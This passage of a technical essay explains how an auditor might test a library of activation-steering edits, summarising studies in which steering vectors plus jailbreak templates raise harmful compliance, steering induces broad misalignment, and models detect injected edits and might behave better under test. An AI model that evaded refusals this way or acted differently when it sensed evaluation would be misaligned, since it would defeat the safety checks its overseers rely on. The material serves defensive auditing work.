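One can object that this is an ordinary problem. Every language model meets untested prompts, and each new prompt produces activations that nobody has seen. People deploy these models anyway, after testing a sample of prompts. Assistants that look up documents and paste them into the prompt also face too many combinations to test. Weller and colleagues describe a retrieval benchmark, QUEST, with 325,000 documents and 20 relevant ones per query. There are about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 documents, and the benchmark has 3,357 test queries.

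Most of this objection is right. The zero-failure limit, Good–Turing estimation and stratified sampling work the same way for prompts, documents and edits. Ordinary models also don't respond smoothly to small changes in wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write non-adversarial rewordings of harmful requests, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings.

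Retrieval adds its own jumps to these. In an ordinary model, a slight shift in the activations shifts the next-token probabilities slightly, but a retriever has boundaries at which an arbitrarily small shift in the query's embedding swaps one edit for another. If the health assistant's vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, replacing one of the four moves their average by 71% of its length. At a hard gate such as the one in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, the edit goes from nothing to full size. Assistants that retrieve text have the same kind of boundary, but those that use plain prompting do not.

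Nobody can read an activation edit, which is its clearest difference from retrieved text. An auditor who sees that the assistant retrieved a leaflet on the wrong drug knows at once what went wrong. She can't tell this from a vector of 2,560 numbers, and its label can mislead her. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* reports on stored dislikes such as "I can't stand jazz music". A vector made by subtracting the opposite statement pushed later replies away from jazz, as intended. One made by subtracting the average of similar statements about other kinds of music pushed replies toward jazz, and the same reversal occurred for every dislike in the study. Both vectors could carry the same label. An engineer can sometimes translate a vector into words by passing it through the model's output layer, but for stored facts this produced the right word only in roughly the last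 sixth of the network.

Adding steering vectors also differs from placing documents side by side in a prompt, because opposed vectors cancel, while documents that contradict each other both remain in the prompt, where the model can use both. A sum of vectors may also push the activations into a state that never occurred during training, whereas models are trained on many texts containing several passages.

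A library that changes between audits causes problems whether it holds documents or edits, because each limit calculated above applies to only one version of the manifest. However, the retriever can supply a short list of the edits used for each answer, while an ordinary prompt has no equally compact description. This makes auditing easier, because the auditor can sort traffic by that list, find the answers that a particular edit affected, and examine that edit.

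## Testing each stored edit on its own

To examine a single edit, an auditor bypasses the retriever, applies the edit by hand and compares the model's answers with its answers to the same queries without the edit. She wants to know whether the edit has the effect its label describes, what else it changes, and at what strength it breaks the model.

### Five measures and a sweep

Take the health assistant's edit "Reassure a worried relative". The auditor needs a set of queries for each of five measures:

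| Measure | Queries | What she counts |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | Questions from worried relatives | Answers that reassure |
| Harmful compliance | Harmful requests, plain and with known attacks | Requests carried out |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous | Requests refused |
| General ability | Exam and arithmetic questions | Correct answers |
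| Coherence | Everyday questions | Fluent answers that stay on the subject |

She has to read the five results together, because an edit can bring harmful compliance down to zero by making the model refuse everything or by turning every answer into gibberish.

When the auditor tests an edit for its intended effect, the grader should not know which answers came from the edited model. The auditor should also try subtracting the edit, which ought to make the answers less reassuring. Labels can be badly wrong, as with the stored dislikes that came back as likes, and some edits do almost nothing. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, limited their main experiments to three behaviours because earlier work had found that many others barely respond to steering.

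A control vector helps explain any damage. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, made one by shuffling the example texts between the two sets before subtracting, so that the result no longer encodes the trait. If the control vector does as much harm as the real one when scaled to the same length, the damage comes from the size of the edit, not its content.

The auditor then repeats the measurements at several strengths. The health assistant averages four vectors, so each one is normally applied at a quarter of the strength α. Testing only at full α would apply each vector at four times its usual strength and could miss harmful effects that appear only at lower strengths. A sensible range is from α/4 to somewhat above α. The live system always edits layer 20, so she needs to test other layers only when the operator is choosing the layer or wants to change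 it.

With 200 queries in each set, testing an edit at one strength and one layer takes 1,000 answers. Testing four strengths at one layer takes 4,000 answers per edit, or four million for the whole library. Testing the library at six strengths on each of five layers would take 30 million.

The auditor sends the same requests to the edited and unedited models, so she can count the answers that changed. Suppose the answers to six of 200 harmful requests changed, all from refusal to compliance. If the edit made no difference, six changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. But with 1,000 edits to test, some harmless ones will fail by chance, so she should retest each failure on fresh requests before asking the operator to remove the edit.

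### Harmful requests, plain and disguised

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, ran a sweep of this kind on six models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3B to 32B. They contrasted opposite answers to multiple-choice questions to build vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none of them explicitly about refusal. They applied each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 while the model answered 100 harmful requests, given either as plain text or inside one of two simple, published prompt templates for getting round refusals. A judge model classified the answers as safe, harmful or incomprehensible.

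In the leading example, Qwen2.5 14B complied with 4% of the harmful requests when unedited, 42% when steered toward "Self-Awareness", and 80% when a simple attack accompanied the same edit. Edits typically changed the compliance rate on plain requests by less than 15 points. With the attacks, increases often exceeded 30 points, and the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50.

The 42% looks unusually high. When Li and Kasneci, two members of the same team, steered the same model at strength 1.5 with three edits, including self-awareness, compliance with plain harmful requests rose by only 5.2 points on average. They used a different grader, and such choices can greatly affect a figure like this. The increases under attack were better supported, ranging from 12 to 48 points across six attacks for the same model and strength.

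The labels were a poor guide to the edits' effects. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally raised harmful compliance, as one might expect, but steering toward coordinating with other AIs or opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it. The edit toward opposing LGBTQ rights also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. An auditor who tested only the edits with suspicious names would miss some of the dangerous ones.

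Testing plain harmful requests is also not enough. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied edits meant to reduce over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They define specificity as an edit's ability to change only its target, and divide it into three parts. General specificity means that the edit preserves fluency and unrelated skills. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour, here the refusal of harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it preserves this behaviour even under attack.

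They tried five methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and chose strengths that raised compliance with harmless requests without raising it much on harmful ones. For the last part of the test, they combined 25 attack prompts with 100 harmful requests. These are the results for a plain mean-difference vector whose example texts included refusals of harmful requests:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe answers to plain harmful requests | Safe answers under attack |
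|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

On three of the four models, this edit would pass a test that used only plain requests. On those requests, it seems to make Gemma 2 2B slightly safer. But under attack, safety fell for all 20 combinations of method and model.

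### The most dangerous strength

A stronger edit isn't always more harmful, as Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, to behave badly in unrelated areas too. Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether an activation edit could carry this over to a model that had never had the training. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on programming requests answered with insecure code. They then ran the copy and the original on the same 6,000 prompts and subtracted:

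v = mean(activations of the fine-tuned copy) − mean(activations of the original)

They added this vector, derived from training on insecure code, to the original model and tested it on two standard sets of harmful requests unrelated to code. The unedited model gave no coherent harmful answers. The steered model gave them to 23.3% of the first set and 35.3% of the second, more than the fine-tuned copy did (19.8% and 28.7%). Across six models from three families, the steered models' rate of such answers on the first set ranged from 11.2% for Gemma 3 12B to 57.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. Vectors derived from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so the harmful answers depended on the edit's content and not just on disturbing the activations.

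Both sets contain only direct harmful requests, so the experiment is good evidence of a broad loss of refusal but weaker evidence of emergent misalignment in the original sense, which also covers hostile or power-seeking answers to innocent questions.

On Qwen3.5-27B, a sweep over strength gave this pattern:

| Strength α | Coherent harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% (one request in 313) |
| 2.5 | 37.38% |
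| 3 | 12.78% |
| 5 | 0% |

At α = 1, the model was fluent and safe. At α = 5, its average coherence dropped from 94 to 4 on a scale of 100, and only four of 313 answers counted as coherent. An auditor who tried just these two strengths would have found almost no coherent harm. The choice of layers mattered as much, since the edit was most harmful at layers 22 to 25 of the model's 64 and almost harmless at layers 24 and 25 alone.

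Cao and colleagues point out that operators could store steering vectors in a database and retrieve them to suit each request. A vector like theirs might be stored under an innocent label such as "write code". The auditor should therefore test each edit's behaviour and also read a sample of the texts used to create it, which the manifest preserves.

### Side effects far from the label

Harmful compliance is only one of the things an edit can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, cover nine areas of behaviour with 18 datasets, among them bias, hallucination, sycophancy, moral judgement and political opinion. They steered three models with five methods, aiming each time at one target (less refusal, less of one kind of hallucination, or less of one kind of bias), and then measured everything else. They score the intended effect by how much of the possible improvement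 the edit achieves, averaged over the target's datasets:

effectiveness = mean of (steered score − unsteered score) / (1 − unsteered score)

Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect 1, and so does raising it from 0.90 to 0.925. For side effects they use the typical size of the change on all the other datasets:

entanglement = √(mean of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

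Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling, but entanglement can still be low when an edit has a serious fault. If an edit lowers one score by 0.30 and leaves 15 others unchanged, its entanglement is only 0.075. An auditor should set a limit for each score as well as for entanglement.

Edits disturbed social behaviour (such as sycophancy) and normative judgement most. Reasoning changed least, by under 2% on average. Exam questions, a popular check because they are easy to grade, were the measure least likely to reveal a problem here. Edits against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 28 points to the left or 25 to the right, depending on the model. Even when gated, one of these edits made Llama 3.1 8B partly compliant with harmful requests, far more biased and worse at moral judgement.

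Two vectors with the same purpose can also have different side effects. Siu and colleagues built two vectors, each with a different method, to make Llama 3.1 8B invent fewer facts. One also made the model more faithful to the text in its prompt, while the other made it less faithful. An auditor who has approved one accuracy vector therefore still knows little about the next.

Siu and colleagues also used a filter that takes little compute and suits a large library. Before measuring anything else, they discarded every combination of layer and strength that shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount. Without this filter, some edits worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled.

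The broadest comparison so far is SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. They applied its 15 measures to 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. They ran the less resource-intensive tests on all 500 target concepts and the rest on a fixed subset of 50. Increasing the strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No activation edit achieved a stronger intended effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. Auditors should probably ask operators to justify using activation edits for a trait that a prompt could produce.

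Testing only in English is also risky, because it can understate how much an edit harms answers in other languages. HyperSteer, the network that generates a vector from an instruction, increased the intended effect on Gemma 2 2B by 0.79 in English and 0.80 in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, on a scale from 0 to 2. But the relevance of the answers to the question fell by 0.34 in English and by 0.72 in the other languages. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods that Yang and colleagues compared this way.

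### Overlap with the refusal direction

Why would an edit for self-awareness make a model less likely to refuse? Researchers can produce or suppress refusal in many models with a single direction in the activations, which they compute like any other steering vector:

r = mean(activations on harmful requests) − mean(activations on harmless requests)

Li and colleagues propose that an edit made for another purpose can, by chance, point partly along r or partly against it. Suppose activations have two entries, r scaled to length 1 is (0, −1), and the edit is v = (3, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = −1, so each unit of strength pushes the model one unit away from refusal. The cosine similarity between v and r is −1/√10, or about −0.32. Subtracting the part of v that lies along r leaves (3, 0), which has no overlap with r.

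The strongest evidence for this account is a correlation. For each edit, Li and colleagues compared its cosine similarity to r with how quickly harmful compliance rose or fell as the edit's strength increased. Under one of the attacks, similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation between edits in five of the six models, but 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. The overlap also matched the effect on harmless requests in the two cases they examined. The self-awareness edit, which points against refusal, made the Qwen models refuse fewer harmless requests, and the edit against LGBTQ rights, which points toward refusal, made them refuse more.

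Removing the overlap removes only some of the harm, which suggests that overlap is not the whole cause. When Li and colleagues subtracted the refusal part from every edit, the average change in harmful compliance shrank by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The follow-up by Li and Kasneci covered seven attack settings, one of which was the plain request. Across these settings, steering raised the harmful compliance rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 24.5% to 35.0%, and removing the overlap lowered it only to 33.6%. Removing the overlap worked better on Qwen2.5 14B, where steering raised the rate from 9.0% to 26.8% and the removal lowered it to 18.8%.

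Other results don't fit the simple account well. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding an edit and subtracting it both made the model more compliant under most attacks, although if one pushes the model away from refusal, the other should push it toward refusal. One method that Goyal and Daumé tested uses a direction built at right angles to the one that separates harmful from harmless requests, so the two don't overlap. On Qwen2.5 7B, this method raised the share of safe answers to plain harmful requests from 88% to 93%, but it still lowered the share under attack from 60% to 48%.

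Refusal probably depends on several directions, and r captures only one. Li and Kasneci restored refusal to about its unsteered level or better by learning a separate direction to remove from each edit. The directions they learned for different edits were related but not identical, with cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. Later layers may also introduce overlap into an edit that had none. Goyal and Daumé found that harmful requests with an attack attached lay close to harmless ones in the activations they plotted. They suggest that an edit that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. Siu and colleagues saw side effects in many areas besides refusal. They don't claim a mechanism, but suggest that models may store many concepts in overlapping sets of numbers.

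An auditor can use overlap to decide which edits to test first. Computing it takes one multiplication per number in the vector, so she can rank all 1,000 edits in seconds and start with those that point most strongly against refusal. But she should not pass an edit just because its overlap is small.

### Whether the model notices the edit

Testing an edit by injecting it by hand assumes that the model isn't noticing the injection and changing its behavior in response. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) asked seven models whether anyone had added a vector to their activations and, if so, what concept it stood for. Without special training, the models reported 0% to 8% of the edits. After brief fine-tuning on 500 concepts, the best model detected 95.5% of edits for concepts it had not trained on, named the right concept in 71.2% of cases, and raised no false alarms. The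 seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well notice more edits without training.

Detection depended on the edit's strength and on how the researchers made the vector. Trained Gemma 2 9B missed nearly all edits at a strength of α = 0.5, but detected 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. It detected about 90% of mean-difference vectors, but only about 1% of vectors made from a principal component, the method Neural Procedural Memory uses.

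Noticing an edit did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models toward specific wrong answers to factual questions. Gemma 2 9B gave the wrong answer 14.1% of the time before the detection training and 39.6% after. Some of the difference arises because the trained models stayed fluent under strong edits that made the original models produce nonsense.

Because every live answer from the health assistant involves an edit, the presence of an edit doesn't reveal a test, though it would in a model edited only in the laboratory. The assistant could still detect a test if the edit differs from the live ones, and it might then behave better than usual. A single vector at full strength is twice as long as the average of four vectors of the same length at right angles to one another, and a hand-written test script may also apply the vector at different token positions than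 the live software does.

The auditor should inject edits through the live software by forcing the retriever to return the chosen entry, and the strengths she tests should include those at which the entry is normally applied. She can then compare the results with logged live answers to similar queries that used the same edit. If the failure rates differ clearly, testing by hand is not a reliable guide to live behaviour, whether or not detection is the reason. She can also mix edited and unedited runs and ask the model in each whether it notices anything. If its answers reliably distinguish the two, it could treat tests differently from live queries. If they don't, that is much weaker evidence that it couldn't, since the model might notice an edit and not report it.

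### What a fully tested library proves

If all 1,000 edits pass, the auditor can state that each one, applied alone to this model at the tested layer and strengths, had its intended effect and caused no side effect large enough for her tests to detect. She should also state the smallest side effect they could detect. For example, if an edit produced no harmful answers to 200 requests, its harmful compliance rate on requests of that kind is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The claim is also limited to the attacks in her test set, because a new attack may succeed where those failed.

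An auditor who finds each stored edit safe on its own can't conclude that the assistant is safe, because it hardly ever uses an edit alone. She hasn't tested whether the retriever picks the right edits, and small faults can add up when the assistant combines them. If four edits of length 1 each have a cosine similarity of −0.2 to the refusal direction, each might pass, since its push away from refusal is slight. If their remaining components are at right angles to one another, the average of the four has the same push of −0.2 but a length of only 0.53. A composition rule that rescales the average to length 1 increases the push to −0.38, nearly twice that of any edit she tested.

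## Testing which edit is retrieved and when none should be

An auditor can test whether the assistant picks the right edits by treating the retriever and gate as a classifier. She gives them queries already labelled with the right edit and counts the mistakes. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write any answers. Most of the work is labelling the queries.

### Wrong, missing and needless edits

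Take a simple system that applies one edit or none. Two pharmacists label 1,000 patients' questions without seeing what the system retrieved, and decide that 300 need an edit and 700 don't. The auditor then runs the retriever:

| | Right edit | Wrong edit | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions that need an edit | 264 | 21 | 15 |
| 700 questions that need none | – | 28 | 672 |

The system made the right choice for 93.6% of the questions, but that figure combines errors that have quite different consequences. Of the questions that needed an edit, 7% got a wrong one and 5% got none. Of the questions that needed none, 4% got one anyway. When a needed edit is missing, the patient gets the unedited model's answer, which is at least easy to test. A wrong or needless edit may cause behaviour that nobody has tested on such a question.

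The mix of traffic matters as much as the error rates. In this sample, 49 of the 313 edited answers (16%) received an edit they shouldn't have. If only 3% of live questions needed an edit and the three error rates stayed the same, that share would be about 61%.

The health assistant retrieves the four nearest edits for every question, so the labellers must consider all four. When a question needs only two, someone must decide whether the other two do harm. Neural Procedural Memory has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues describe no similarity threshold, so even a task unlike any in memory gets a vector made from the eight nearest past tasks.

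Missed edits are the hardest errors to count. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) explains why for semantic caches, which store a model's past answers and reuse one when a new question resembles an old one. Logs record how often the cache returned something. When it returned nothing, an auditor may have to check the question against every stored entry to find out whether it should have. For the health assistant, that means up to 1,000 judgements per question. The auditor can reduce the work by checking only the 20 or so edits closest to the question, which gives a lower limit on the number missed. She can also write questions for each edit and check whether the retriever finds it, though patients may word their questions differently.

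### How operators set the threshold

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added a similarity gate to a steering vector for refusal, so that the model would refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones. They computed a "condition vector" from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and measured how closely a new prompt's activations align with it. They tried many combinations of layer, threshold and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold, and kept the one with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of prompts opening the gate that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that open it).

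On Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the gated edit raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, and refusals of harmless ones only from 1.0% to 2.4%. These rates combine the gate's errors with the edit's own failures, so an auditor should log the gate's decisions separately. The threshold was chosen for the best F1 on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, and it may not be the best threshold for traffic where harmful requests are rare. Raising a threshold can also lead to more edits. It would have done so in this model, where the gate opened when the similarity was below 0.048.

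Other designs control only one kind of error. The gated store in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* takes its threshold from generic prompts, which limits needless edits to about 5% on similar text but doesn't control how often needed edits are missed. One version of *FineSteer* does the opposite. It sets the threshold near the low end of the scores for queries known to need the edit, so that few of them are missed. Below the threshold, the edit weakens quickly instead of stopping at once. Without the gate, FineSteer's refusal edits were applied to every query, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 97% to 34%. With the gate, accuracy was 95%, and the defence against one of the harder attacks worked equally well.

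Thresholds are specific to each model. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six candidate models for deciding when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied more than threefold across the models, and one model's F1 fell by 28 points when it used another's threshold.

Semantic caches give the clearest measurements of what happens when an operator moves the threshold, since they too look for the nearest stored key and act only if it is near enough. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, ran 60,000 conversational requests through one:

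| Threshold | Answered from the cache | Wrong, as a share of all requests | Wrong, as a share of cached answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 7.1% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 7.4% |

Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved both cache use and errors, so a cached answer was no more likely to be right. The true error rates are probably lower, because a human check found many faulty labels among the most similar pairs. Those labels may also explain why the last column stops falling. The loosest threshold did far worse on short search queries, where it led to wrong answers for 34.3% of all requests.

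No threshold can work if a query that should not match scores at least as high as one that should, because every threshold that admits the right query also admits the wrong one (*Similarity Is Not Validity*, 2026). Suppose the assistant has an edit for adult doses, filed under "How much paracetamol can I take for a fever?" A loosely worded question from an adult might score 0.86 and "How much paracetamol can my baby take for a fever?" 0.91. Adding one condition changes the right answer but barely changes the similarity score. Xin and Abouelseoud give the example of pausing and cancelling a subscription.

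An operator can add a second check for borderline cases. Xin and Abouelseoud had a small model read the new question and the cached answer before the system used that answer. Without special training, the model helped slightly on one dataset and hurt results on another. After training on each dataset's own borderline cases, it beat a plain threshold at all 18 settings tested on three datasets, but training made results worse on customer-support messages whose mix changed over several years. A checker for activation edits would have to judge each edit by its label or source texts, since it couldn't read the vector.

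### A gated memory that recalled dislikes as likes

Vedant Jumle's *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (October 2026) tests both a gate and the content it gates in one experiment. Jumle wanted an assistant to remember what a user said in an earlier conversation without having the words in its prompt.

To store "I can't stand jazz music", the system runs the model on a follow-up message, such as "I want to discover some new music", once after that statement and once after a reference text. It subtracts the activations on the follow-up's tokens:

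Δ = Σ wₜ (hₜ after the statement − hₜ after the reference)

The weights wₜ add up to 1 and are larger where the model is less certain what comes next. The result Δ is the edit, which Jumle calls a shift. Its key k comes from the follow-up alone, so the system files the memory under the situation, looking for music, and not under the remark about jazz. A matrix M holds the keys and shifts. If it holds a single pair, then M = Δkᵀ, and a later query with key q recalls

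Mq = Δ(k · q)

Both keys have length 1, so k · q is their cosine similarity, and a query with a similarity of 0.6 gets 60% of the shift. The system adds αMq at three late layers if the similarity is above the threshold, and adds nothing otherwise.

Jumle pre-registered the study, fixing the claims and the rules for judging them before running anything. The study used 41 statements: 15 broad preferences such as being vegetarian, 8 dislikes, 6 narrower preferences and 12 facts. Each statement had its own memory, written from three follow-ups. Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B answered later prompts with the memory, without it, and with the statement itself in the prompt. The controls included a random vector and another statement's shift, both behind the same gate.

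The gate rarely opened on unrelated prompts. It opened somewhere on 3.5% of them in the smaller model and 4.0% in the larger. At α = 2, 98.4% and 98.2% of the replies to those prompts were identical, token for token, to replies generated without any memory. With the gate forced open, only 5.7% and 10.1% were identical.

What came through the gate was often wrong. A language model graded each reply +1 if its recommendations suited the user, −1 if they went against the user's wishes, and 0 if they did neither or made no sense. As mentioned earlier, stored dislikes could come back as likes, depending on the reference. These are the average changes compared with having no memory:

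| Reference subtracted | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite ("I'm a huge jazz fan") | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Average of similar dislikes (rock, pop and so on) | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| No statement | −0.25 | −0.31 |

To see why, treat the statement roughly as dislike + jazz. Subtracting liking + jazz leaves dislike − liking, which is the attitude the user expressed. Subtracting dislike + other music leaves jazz − other music, which pushes the model toward jazz. If nothing is subtracted, both parts remain, and Jumle argues that the jazz part dominates because models represent negation weakly. When the user who couldn't stand jazz asked for music to cook to, the 9B model recommended Miles Davis and Bill Evans.

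With the memory, at most 15% of replies used the fact properly, compared with 96% to 98% when the fact was in the prompt. At α = 2, the model tended to repeat the dog's name. Broad preferences had a weak effect on replies at α = 1, and at α = 2 the grader found 61% of the smaller model's replies incoherent. The claim about broad preferences failed its pre-registered test, although three graders from other model families, voting together, found a clear effect.

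The dislike result comes from seven or eight statements and one family of models, and Jumle did not do the planned human check of the grades. But the average was in the wrong direction under every grader that passed a basic sanity check, so the reversal itself is fairly well supported.

An auditor who tested only the gate would have given this memory an excellent score, because the system retrieved the right memory at the right time, even though the memory held the reverse of what the user had said. After the retrieval test, she needs to check whether the answers to queries that retrieved the right edit do what the operator intended. Jumle's control, which puts another entry's shift behind the same gate, is worth copying, because a good retrieval score means little if swapping the edits doesn't change the answers.

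The low rate of false openings is also per memory. If each of 1,000 such memories opens on 3.5% of unrelated prompts, an unrelated query would open 35 of them on average. To reduce that number, the operator would have to make every gate stricter and miss more edits that should be applied.

### RILKE's router as the library grows

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, tested a router with thousands of entries. Their system, RILKE, corrects or adds facts. Each fact has a small trained module that changes the activation h at a middle layer:

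h′ = h + Rᵀ(Ah + b − Rh)

The module replaces the activation's components along the four directions given by R with new values, Ah + b, so the size of the edit depends on the query. A module's key is the model's activation at the last token of the question used in training. For each query, the router finds the key with the highest cosine similarity and applies its module if the similarity exceeds 0.9. Otherwise it applies none. To save memory, RILKE can group similar facts into clusters that share a module.

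Liu and colleagues reworded the training questions and counted how many reached the right module:

| Facts stored | Dataset | Modules | Sent to the right module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | UnKE | Shared | Over 93% |
| Over 1,500 | UnKE and EditEverything | Shared | Over 95% |
| 15,000 | ZsRE | One per fact | 51% |
| 15,000 | ZsRE | Shared | 79% |

With 15,000 facts in the library, the system retrieved the wrong fact for about half the rewordings. This larger library also used a different dataset, made up of short factual questions, so its size may not be the only cause of the errors. RankRAG, a text-retrieval system with an extra ranking step, did about as badly on the same questions, ranking the right fact first for 48% of them and in the top four for 83%. When facts share modules, the test is easier to pass because retrieving any fact in the right cluster counts as correct.

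The gate rejected over 98% of 5,000 unrelated exam questions, but this is a mild test because exam questions look nothing like the biographical questions in the library. Liu and colleagues give a harder example, in which a question about Bae Geu-rin's achievements in fashion has a similarity of 0.98 to its paraphrase and 0.93 to a question about William Watson's achievements in medicine. Both scores are above the threshold of 0.9, though they present the example as a success because the paraphrase is closer. If the library held the fact about Bae and nothing closer to the question about Watson, the router would apply Bae's module to Watson. An auditor should therefore test a gate mainly with questions that are built like the stored ones but ask about people, drugs or conditions the library doesn't cover.

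The misrouted rewordings tended to introduce or emphasize a word related to the wrong cluster. When a question about a singer's career used the word "characterize", the router sent it to a cluster about musical style. When a question about a man's occupation put more weight on the word "evidence", the router sent it to a cluster of questions about evidence. Neither rewording changed the question's meaning.

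### The margin and the rewording test

A query's margin is its distance from the point at which the retrieval result would change. For a retriever that returns the k nearest edits, the margin is the similarity of the last edit returned minus that of the first edit left out. For a gate, it is the distance between the best similarity and the threshold. If a system has both, the margin is the smaller of the two. The question about warfarin and ibuprofen has a margin of 0.01, the difference in similarity between its fourth and fifth nearest edits.

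If queries and keys are vectors of length 1 and a change in wording moves the query by a distance d, each similarity changes by at most d, and the gap between two similarities by at most 2d. The chosen edits are therefore guaranteed to stay the same as long as d is less than half the margin. Half the margin is 0.005 for the warfarin question, and real rewordings move the query much further. Bae's question and its paraphrase have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they are √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2 apart, or 40 times that distance. So the guarantee is mostly useful against numerical rounding. For changes in wording, the auditor can use the margin to choose which queries to try first, but she has to measure whether the chosen edits change.

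She takes real queries and changes each in four ways: she rewords it, translates it, adds irrelevant detail, and continues the conversation. For each version she records the chosen edits and the answer. To compare two sets of edits she divides the number they share by the number that appear in either, a measure called Jaccard overlap. If one edit out of four changes, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The warfarin question might give these invented results:

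| Version | Edits replaced | Overlap | Margin | Warns about bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.01 | Yes |
| Reworded | None | 1.00 | 0.03 | Yes |
| In Spanish | "Use plain words" | 0.60 | 0.02 | Yes |
| With a sentence about her worry | "Answer first, explain afterwards" | 0.60 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Follow-up: "And how many a day?" | Three, including "Warn about drug interactions" | 0.14 | 0.04 | No |

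Two of the changes in the edits did not affect the advice. The follow-up failed because this retriever uses only the latest message, which doesn't mention warfarin. The follow-up also had the largest margin, which shows that a retriever can be wrong even when its margin is large.

Suppose an auditor tests 500 queries with one paraphrase each, and the chosen set of edits changes for 140. The advice changes in an important way for 14 of those 140 (10%) and for 7 of the other 360 (1.9%). The different edits may have caused the extra changes, but the paraphrases that changed the set may also be the ones furthest from the original wording. To separate these explanations, the auditor can rerun the 14 paraphrases with the original edits forced on. If 10 of them return to the original advice, the different edits probably changed the advice in about 2% of all paraphrases. Sampling can also change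 the advice, so the auditor should repeat each run several times and count how often the advice changes when the same query is sent twice. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) uses reruns of the same query as its baseline for shopping assistants that search the web.

The auditor should report results for each kind of change to the query separately. In image searches with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, *PRSM* (2025) found that about 89% of the top 100 results remained after a superficial change to the start of the query, but only 63% to 74% remained when the rewording touched the attributes being searched for. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that switching language changed the websites behind Google's answers more than paraphrasing did. Part of that difference must arise because each language has different web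 pages, which doesn't apply to an edit library, but the finding is still reason enough not to test English paraphrases in place of translations.

Long conversations need attention because designs set the gate at different times. The design in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) sets it at the last token of the prompt and keeps that setting for the whole answer. Lee and colleagues' gate can open partway through an answer and then stays open. Jumle's gate uses an average over everything the user has written so far, so one message about warfarin after nine equally long ones about gardening makes up only a tenth of the query.

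A retriever can also be too stable. If the user adds that her mother has kidney disease, the edits ought to change. The test set therefore needs pairs of nearly identical questions with different right answers, and the auditor should count a failure when the retriever returns the same edits for both.

### Who can influence retrieval and write to the library

Anyone who can put text in front of the retriever can influence which edit it picks. Users do this through their wording, and *FineSteer* acknowledges that someone might word a harmful request so that it stays below the gate's threshold. If the assistant pastes a web page into the prompt and the retriever reads the whole prompt, the page's author can also influence the edit. The auditor should find out exactly which text the retriever reads, then add harmless documents on other subjects to her test queries and see whether the chosen edits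 change. Jumle's design reads only the user's messages, so a document can't affect the edit unless the user pastes it in.

Writing to the library is more serious, because one stored entry can affect many later answers. In the health assistant, only the operator's engineers add edits, but in Jumle's memory a user's sentence directly becomes an edit. Neural Procedural Memory builds its library from the agent's own past runs, so in a real online shop, text from sellers' pages would affect the stored activations.

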